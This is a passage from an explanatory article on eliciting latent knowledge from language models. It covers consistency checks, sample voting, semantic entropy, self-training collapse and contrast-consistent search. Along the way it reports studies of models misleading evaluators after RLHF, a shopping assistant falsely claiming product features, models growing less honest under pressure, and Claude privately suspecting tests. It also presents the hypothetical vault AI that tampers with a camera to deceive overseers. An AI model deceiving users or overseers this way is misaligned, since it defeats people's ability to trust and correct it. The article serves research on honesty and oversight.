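# Consistency-based elicitation of latent knowledge from language models and the limits of certainty

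## What a language model says and what it may know

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model can give a false answer even when its internal calculations contain the correct information. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model represents internally but may not state in its outputs. Elicitation means getting a model to reveal or use information or abilities it already has.

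One family of elicitation methods searches for answers that are consistent with each other. If a model answers yes to a question, it should answer no to the negated question, and it should give the same answer to two wordings of one question. These methods are unsupervised, meaning that they use no labels for which answers are correct, so they might still work where people cannot check the answers. But false answers can also be consistent with each other, a point philosophers discussed long before language models existed.

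### How a model comes to give false answers

Training begins with a very large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

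This procedure does not train a model for truth directly, but representing facts helps it predict text. For example, a model that represents which city is the capital of France will better predict encyclopedias, travel guides and news reports. For this reason, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, expected models to develop internal representations related to truth. They also explained that a base model's outputs may still be false because it imitates what people write, which includes many false things.

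*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes errors a language model makes by imitating its training text from errors it makes because it has not learned enough. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, repeating a false claim it had learned from its training text. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. Some came from fiction, such as GPT-3's advice to invite a suspected vampire in and then stake him.

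They wrote 817 questions to provoke answers of this type. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for a human participant. The 58% doesn't measure how truthful the model is in general, because they kept over half of the questions only after GPT-3 failed on them. The largest models tended to do worst. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that this trend has since reversed. But training a model to predict text still rewards it for repeating a misconception wherever that is the likelier continuation.

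Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Their ratings track correctness only as far as they can check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which approval rose but correctness did not necessarily improve. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

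*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that could look up whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the model still claimed the feature was there in 11.8% of cases before it was trained for user satisfaction and in 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave in a separate multiple-choice question. They concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

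### Activations and probes

That estimate of belief came from the model's outputs, but researchers can also examine the computation that produces them. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from these activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher typically runs true and false statements through the model, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum of them that is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe also correctly sorts statements that weren't used to fit it, the activations carry information about truth. This doesn't establish whether the model uses that information when it answers.

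Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model 1,200 logic problems. Each one listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions did follow. The other half contained a single change of meaning that spoiled them. The model answered YES 1,200 times and so scored exactly 50%. A probe on its activations, which they tested on logical structures absent from the fitting data, reached an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

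Most of the model's apparently hidden knowledge was available in its output probabilities, though not in its one-word answers. Just before it answers, a model computes one score for YES and another for NO, and Villuri and colleagues looked at the difference between the two. Without a probe, that difference ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The YES score was always higher, but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off, which is a single number, raised accuracy to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

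Other experiments suggest that more knowledge is hidden than this. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A probe beat every score computed from output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, although the gap was 57% for one model and only 14% for another. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, but the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Villuri and colleagues are wary of tests in which models write free answers, because in their trials ten surface features of the answer text did as well as a probe. It is therefore unsettled how much knowledge the outputs fail to reveal, and the amount probably varies a good deal by model and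 task.

The same caution applies to a medical result in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). A probe separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a 53-point gap. But AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the 45.1% measures detection at one fixed cut-off. A badly placed cut-off, as in the logic test, could account for much of the difference.

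Activations can also carry information about the model's own situation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. On a standard coding benchmark, the text indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the rate was 16%, and Claude never voiced the suspicion. The tool sometimes invents details, so Anthropic looks for themes in its output and tries to confirm them by other means.

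### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Fitting an ordinary probe requires examples with known answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what to do about questions whose answers nobody can supply. Their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, came from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might end with the diamond gone and the camera altered so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account. In some sense, then, it "knows" that the camera is wrong, while the people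 who watch the predicted video see nothing wrong. They need the system's own answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can train the system on easy cases, where they are sure what happened. In hard cases, their labels would only record how things looked to them, and the system might learn to report what a person would conclude from the video. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to find a training method that makes a model answer from its own information even when no human can check the answer. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking helps the model do its task.

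*ARC's first technical report*, which announced the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, a person thinks of a diamond as being in a vault or in a robber's bag, but the AI might represent only what is at each point in space.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use "latent" to mean hidden from whoever is asking. For instance, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can work out the shapes of objects from them. Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, and they prove that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that predicts the evaluator's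 verdict can earn the same feedback as an honest one. The theorem does not rule out methods that read activations, such as the one Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their method uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and searches for a pattern that fits this constraint.

### Four meanings of coherence

Coherence is how well a set of answers fits together. Researchers use the word, or near synonyms, for several kinds of fit:

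- Logical consistency: all the answers can be correct together. "22 + 59 = 81" and "22 + 59 = 237" cannot.
- Probabilistic coherence: the model's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. If it gives 0.8 to "cats are mammals", it gives 0.2 to "cats are not mammals".
- Stability across wordings: the answer stays the same when the question changes only in form. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the French capital?" both get "Paris".
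- Mutual predictability: the model can infer each label in a set from all the other labels. Given nineteen sums, with the right ones marked true and the wrong ones false, it expects "true" for a correct twentieth.

A model can do well on one of these kinds of consistency and badly on another. The small model in the logic test was perfectly stable when the experimenters reordered the options, answering YES each time. But it also mostly answered YES when they negated the question, so it was endorsing both a claim and its denial. A model that gives 0.5 to every statement and 0.5 to its negation satisfies the probability rule for negations but provides no information about which statements are true.

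Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe a method that looks for mutually predictable labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They found a similar loophole, since giving every item the same label makes each label easy to predict from the rest. They closed it by adding simple logical constraints, such as that two different answers to one arithmetic problem cannot both be true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses a closely related measure, coherence, which it defines as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, or how probable the model makes them all together.

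### Coherence, belief and truth

Whether a model's answers are coherent, whether they are what the model believes, and whether they are true are three different questions, though it is easy to take a yes to one as a yes to the others.

Answers can be consistent without being true or believed. For example, a model could answer questions from a well-edited detective novel, in which the dates agree and the train times support the alibis. Its answers could be consistent, stable and easy to predict from one another, even though the murder never happened and the novelist does not believe it did. Bertrand Russell used the possibility of coherent fiction to argue against philosophers who defined truth as coherence.

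A sincere belief can also be false. People who think that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis are sincere, and the belief may be consistent with everything else they think about joints. If a model has absorbed the same misconception, so that its activations and outputs agree, a perfect elicitation method would return the false answer, because such a method reports what the model believes.

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction. They asked each model neutral questions about a fact several times and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They then raised the same fact in a situation that gave the model a reason to lie. They measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation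 of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that only counted correct answers would have missed the second trend. The benchmark defines consistent answers to neutral questions as beliefs, though philosophers disagree about what a system must do to have a belief.

### Credence and conditional probability

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that A is true if B is. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true.

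Suppose that a list contains 100 claims, of which 60 are true. A model labels 50 of the 100 claims "true", and 45 of those are true. Someone who picks a claim at random should start with a credence of 0.6 that it is true. If they learn that the model labelled it "true", their credence should rise to 45/50, or 0.9. If they learn that it did not, their credence should fall to 0.3, because 15 of the other 50 claims are true. The probability that a claim is true given that the model labels it "true", 0.9, differs from the probability that the model labels a claim "true" given that it is true, which is 45/60, or 0.75.

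We could move from 0.6 to 0.9 only because somebody had checked the list and counted the 45. In the cases that Christiano and colleagues care about, nobody can do that count, so we can only examine how the answers fit with one another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can pass one well-known consistency test as well as knowledge does. To learn what a model believes, we would therefore also need a way to pick out its own answers from the many other sets that fit together. Agreement may raise the probability of uncertain answers, but it is much less clear that it could ever make them certain without an independent premise, a claim whose support does not come from its fit with the answers under test.

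## Comparing a model's answers across wordings, samples and linked questions

The simplest tests of coherence compare a model's answers when a researcher asks one question many times, rewords it, or asks several questions whose answers constrain one another. These tests use only the model's outputs, not its activations, so they work even on commercial models that outsiders can access only by sending text.

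### Voting over sampled answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software that runs it usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation to choose better answers in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, and kept the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Google's PaLM scored 56.5% when it always picked the likeliest token and 74.4% with self-consistency. UL2, a much weaker model, only went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

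Choosing the most common answer across samples works when a model's mistakes lead to different answers. Correct solutions to a sum all give the same number, while faulty ones can give many, so the right answer can win without a majority. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about four. But if a single wrong answer comes up 40% of the time and the right one still 30%, the wrong answer will probably win, and drawing more samples makes that more likely.

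*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents voting as a standard technique. According to the guide, accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, though with diminishing returns after about 40. That can be true of the average over a benchmark but isn't true of every question, because more samples give a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong.

Agreement among sampled answers carries information that a model's confidence in a single solution may lack. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM gave to the solution behind it. With the raw probabilities, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 59.9%. With probabilities adjusted for solution length, accuracy was about 74%, no better than the plain vote, because the adjusted probabilities were similar for right and wrong solutions.

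### Measuring the spread of meanings

Counting votes is harder when the answers are sentences rather than numbers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but are worded differently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped answers by meaning. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as false answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

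The semantic entropy method samples ten answers to a question. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. In the simpler version, *p* is the share of the answers in a group, and the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. High entropy is a sign that the answer may be a confabulation.

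Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. A classifier that they fitted to the models' activations, using labelled answers, reached 0.687. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong, though, as when the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

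Researchers still use semantic entropy, though some have criticised it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that it fails in some scenarios, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) calls it unreliable because small changes to a model can shift the probabilities behind it. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes semantic entropy and takes low values to suggest "factual grounding". This is a stronger claim than the method's inventors make. Farquhar, one of them, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

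### Errors that repeat in every sample

Consistent mistakes are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families science and trivia questions. They took each model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same wrong thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made self-consistent errors about as often as small models, or slightly more often. Sampling can therefore expose a smaller share of larger models' mistakes.

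Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that stayed the same, which is no better than guessing. This follows almost from the definition, because entropy is close to zero when every sample agrees, and correct answers can hardly score lower.

Probes on the models' activations did better. When Tan and colleagues fitted them on one question set and tested them on the other, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 on the rest. The activations carried some information about errors that resampling could not reveal, although fitting the probes required labelled answers. Adding activations from a different model also helped, because two models often repeat different mistakes.

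If a model always gives the same false answer, it may have absorbed a misconception from its training text, or it may have learned to give that answer even though its activations represent the truth. Sampling more answers cannot distinguish these cases.

### Linked questions

Comparing answers to different questions can expose some errors that repetition misses, as the negated questions did in the logic test. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea for cases where nobody knows the right answer. In their example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster gives less, we know before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

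Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.7 and event B a probability of 0.6. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, with A happening in 70 and B in 60. Since 70 and 60 add up to 130, at least 30 futures must contain both events. At most 60 can, because B happens in only 60. The probability of "A and B" must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.6. In general, it lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

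Suppose a model gives probabilities for A, B and "A and B", with B at 0.6 and "A and B" at 0.65. At least one of its answers must be wrong, because both events together can't be more likely than B alone. Comparing the answers doesn't show which is wrong, since either lowering "A and B" to 0.6 or raising B to 0.65 would remove the conflict. If the model instead gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5, its three answers are consistent, but they could still all be far off. A second model that answered 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 would pass the same check, and the two models can't both be right.

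If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so ten separate pairs of contradictory answers contain at least ten errors. But a model that passes every consistency check could still be wrong on every question. Even proving an error requires an independent assumption that the questions are linked in the way the tester thinks. If one question is meant to negate another but there is a case that neither covers, answers that seem to conflict may be compatible. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked their reworded questions by hand.

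They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants in all. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Check | What a consistent forecaster must do | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Give an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Give the same probability whatever the wording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
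| Monotonicity | Never predict, for example, that a later 100-metre world record will be slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Make P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3% and Bayes' rule violations to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five questions and may be chance, but the instruction clearly did not reduce these other two kinds of violation.

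Chess programs that play far better than any human also fail such checks, though rarely. Rotating or mirroring a position in ways that don't affect the game could change the program Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared consistency with accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that were settled only after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

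To measure inconsistency, they treated probabilities as prices. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. The measure is the profit that such a gambler can guarantee. For an event with probability *p* whose negation gets probability *q*, it is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This measure is zero when *p* and *q* sum to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 1 by 0.1, but the measure is about 0.06 for that pair because it penalizes errors near certainty more heavily. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

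On those questions, less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the check. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 for the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), but only 0.14 for the limits on P(A or B). On questions made from news articles, the correlation for negation was −0.36, so forecasters with more negation errors were, if anything, more accurate.

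The conditional rule is harder to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and "A and B" checks, but fails this one because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues also tried making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent. For each question they generated a linked one, such as its negation, and adjusted the forecasts until they were consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. To see whether consistency can predict accuracy over longer periods, they also published 3,000 checks on questions whose answers will be known in 2028.

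Agreement between wordings can be an especially weak sign of truth. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Raj and others, who found little or no correlation between how consistently a model answered paraphrased questions and how accurate it was on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it however the question is worded.

### Training a model to agree with itself

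If the most common answer is usually right, developers might be able to improve a model by training it towards that answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without using their correct answers. The model answers a problem 64 times. Each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the method then finds the most common answer again using the updated model.

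After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On average, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote of the original model, so the training did more than teach the model to reproduce its original majority answers.

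These gains are surprising because, at the start of training, the most common answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of the AIME problems. Yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". However, when the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is also wrong.

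In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on larger sets of problems with the same kind of reward. At first it improved as fast as a copy trained with the correct answers. On the hardest set, with 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because the reward was based on agreement among the model's own answers.

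Later experiments found the same rise and fall. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested five rewards computed from a model's own outputs under varying values of four training settings, and training eventually collapsed in every combination tested. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), base models improved and then declined, while models already trained as assistants tended to get worse.

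*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) presents a simplified model of training that helps explain how a right answer disappears. In one version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is the answer's own probability. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers.

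Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, the right answer 0.3, and three other wrong answers 0.1 each. The average reward is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.03, or 0.28. The right answer's probability is just above this, so at first it rises. But the leading wrong answer's probability grows faster, which raises the average. Once the average passes the right answer's probability, the right answer becomes less and less likely, until the model almost never gives it.

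Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and saw something similar. Across three models, only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were ones a model could solve at first but then got worse at. The average score can hide this. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500, yet got worse at 53.8% of the problems. On the problems it lost or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early on and almost none in the last third of training.

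Stronger models suffered much less. Qwen3-4B went from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500 and got worse at only 0.8% of the problems. Just 0.4% counted as newly learned, so training on agreement worked here as elicitation, with most of the gain coming from the model more reliably giving answers it could already reach.

Several remedies delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by taking the votes only once, from the original model. They could also stop training at the peak by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reduced collapse by using a second view of the data and by separating the reward from the model being trained. *SelectTTRL* (2026) trained on a chosen 35% of the questions, partly to avoid very hard ones where the vote is unreliable. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, against 36.7% for training on all the questions,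 a difference of two problems out of 30.

Rewarding rare answers can also keep the correct answer among those a model samples. Hwang and Hwang found that such a bonus prevented collapse on MATH-500 and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was correct, though the average single answer became less accurate. They also proved that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it cannot overturn a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes errors caused by an unrepresentative sample from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong, and finds that more data does not necessarily reduce the second kind.

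Correcting a wrong majority answer requires evidence from a source other than the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that checks answers with an external tool and factors the results into the vote. The small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 when trained with this method, compared with 15.8% when trained on the majority vote alone.

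## Contrast-consistent search: reading yes-or-no answers from inside the model

A model's activations can carry information about errors that the model repeats in every sample, but Tan and colleagues needed labelled answers to read that information. Burns and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to fit a probe without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. CCS looks for a weighted sum of the activations, called a direction, that gives opposite readings for the two answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would behave this way.

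### Building the contrast pairs

The researcher writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts are a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher can do the same for any task with two exclusive answers, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative".

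The model then processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, because each text already contains one. Its weights stay fixed throughout.

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give opposite readings for every pair without detecting which text is true. Burns and colleagues therefore average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations. They do the same separately for the "No" texts.

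Suppose that one of the activations is 10 for texts ending in "Yes" and 0 for texts ending in "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. For a question whose answer is yes, the "Yes" text gives 11 and the "No" text gives −1. For a question whose answer is no, they give 9 and 1. If the list contains equally many of each kind of question, the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average 0. Subtracting each group's average from its values removes the effect of the last word, leaving 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

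The subtraction works less well when most questions have the same answer. If 90% of the answers are yes, the averages are 10.8 and −0.8, and most texts are only 0.2 away from zero. The variance due to truth falls from 1 to 0.36, which makes truth harder to find among everything else that varies. If all the answers are yes, the subtraction removes truth completely. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which they could do only because they had the labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data can prevent CCS from working, and argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised.

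### The probe and its loss

The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant. A function called the sigmoid then turns this sum, *s*, into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. Burns and colleagues interpret *p* as the probability that the text is true. Let p(yes) be the probe's output for the text ending in "Yes", and p(no) its output for the text ending in "No".

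Training looks for the weights that minimise a loss, which is a number that measures how far the readings depart from what the researcher wants. For one pair, the loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two readings add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is the confidence loss, the square of the smaller reading, which is zero only if at least one reading is 0. These are the losses for some possible readings:

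| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the consistency loss alone, a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every text. It would score better than a probe that output 0.9 for one answer and 0.2 for the other, although only the second probe distinguishes the answers. Adding the confidence loss reverses that ranking. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could minimize it by outputting 0 for every text.

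The last two rows have the same loss, so training doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations and reported the higher accuracy.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which again required no labels.

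To answer a question, they averaged p(yes) and 1 − p(no), since both should equal the probability that the answer is yes. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the average is 0.85 and the answer is yes. If p(no) is 0.8 instead, the average is 0.55 and the answer is still yes. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) points out that the average is above 0.5 whenever p(yes) is larger than p(no). The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two texts' activations, and CCS doesn't need a boundary that separates all the true texts from all the false ones.

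### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models released between 2019 and 2021, all very weak by today's standards. The ten datasets covered sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense, questions about a passage, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset had about nine prompts, or ways of wording the task. The researchers trained the probes on 60% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

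*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compares CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without worked examples. To strengthen this baseline, the paper calibrates it by moving the cut-off between the two answers until the model gives each one half of the time. This raises its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The paper also fits a probe with the correct labels to estimate the best a probe could do.

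| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

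CCS was also less sensitive than calibrated prompting to the wording of the task. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

The four-point advantage in accuracy came mostly from T5, without which CCS would have been ahead by only about two points on average. The probe fitted with labels did much better than CCS on every model, so the activations contained much information that CCS missed. The result was still striking, because CCS slightly outperformed the models' own answers without using them or any labels. According to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a commentary on the experiments, people often got "a bit carried away" with the conclusions they drew.

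### Misleading the model's outputs

CCS would be most useful where a model's outputs are false but its activations represent the truth. To imitate this, Burns and colleagues put a series of questions with absurd answers before each prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon and that American life expectancy was ten years. They hoped the model would continue the pattern and answer the next question wrongly.

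UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the best-known evidence that the method can recover knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's outputs, but it comes from a single model. The false answers hardly affected the other models, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%.

It is also unclear why UnifiedQA got worse. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had similar effects, so the unusual text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. After film reviews, the model had become more likely to predict numbers and other irrelevant tokens, and less likely to predict "positive" or "negative". Burns and colleagues took this as some evidence of imitation, since several answers in the prefix were numbers. But a model that predicts numbers after a film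 review is confused about the task, which is different from knowing the answer and stating the opposite. They did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no way to do so.

The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA CCS probed. The figures above are for the encoder, which reads the input. In the decoder, which produces the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when the false answers were present, almost as large a drop as for prompting.

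### Where the probe works and whether it transfers

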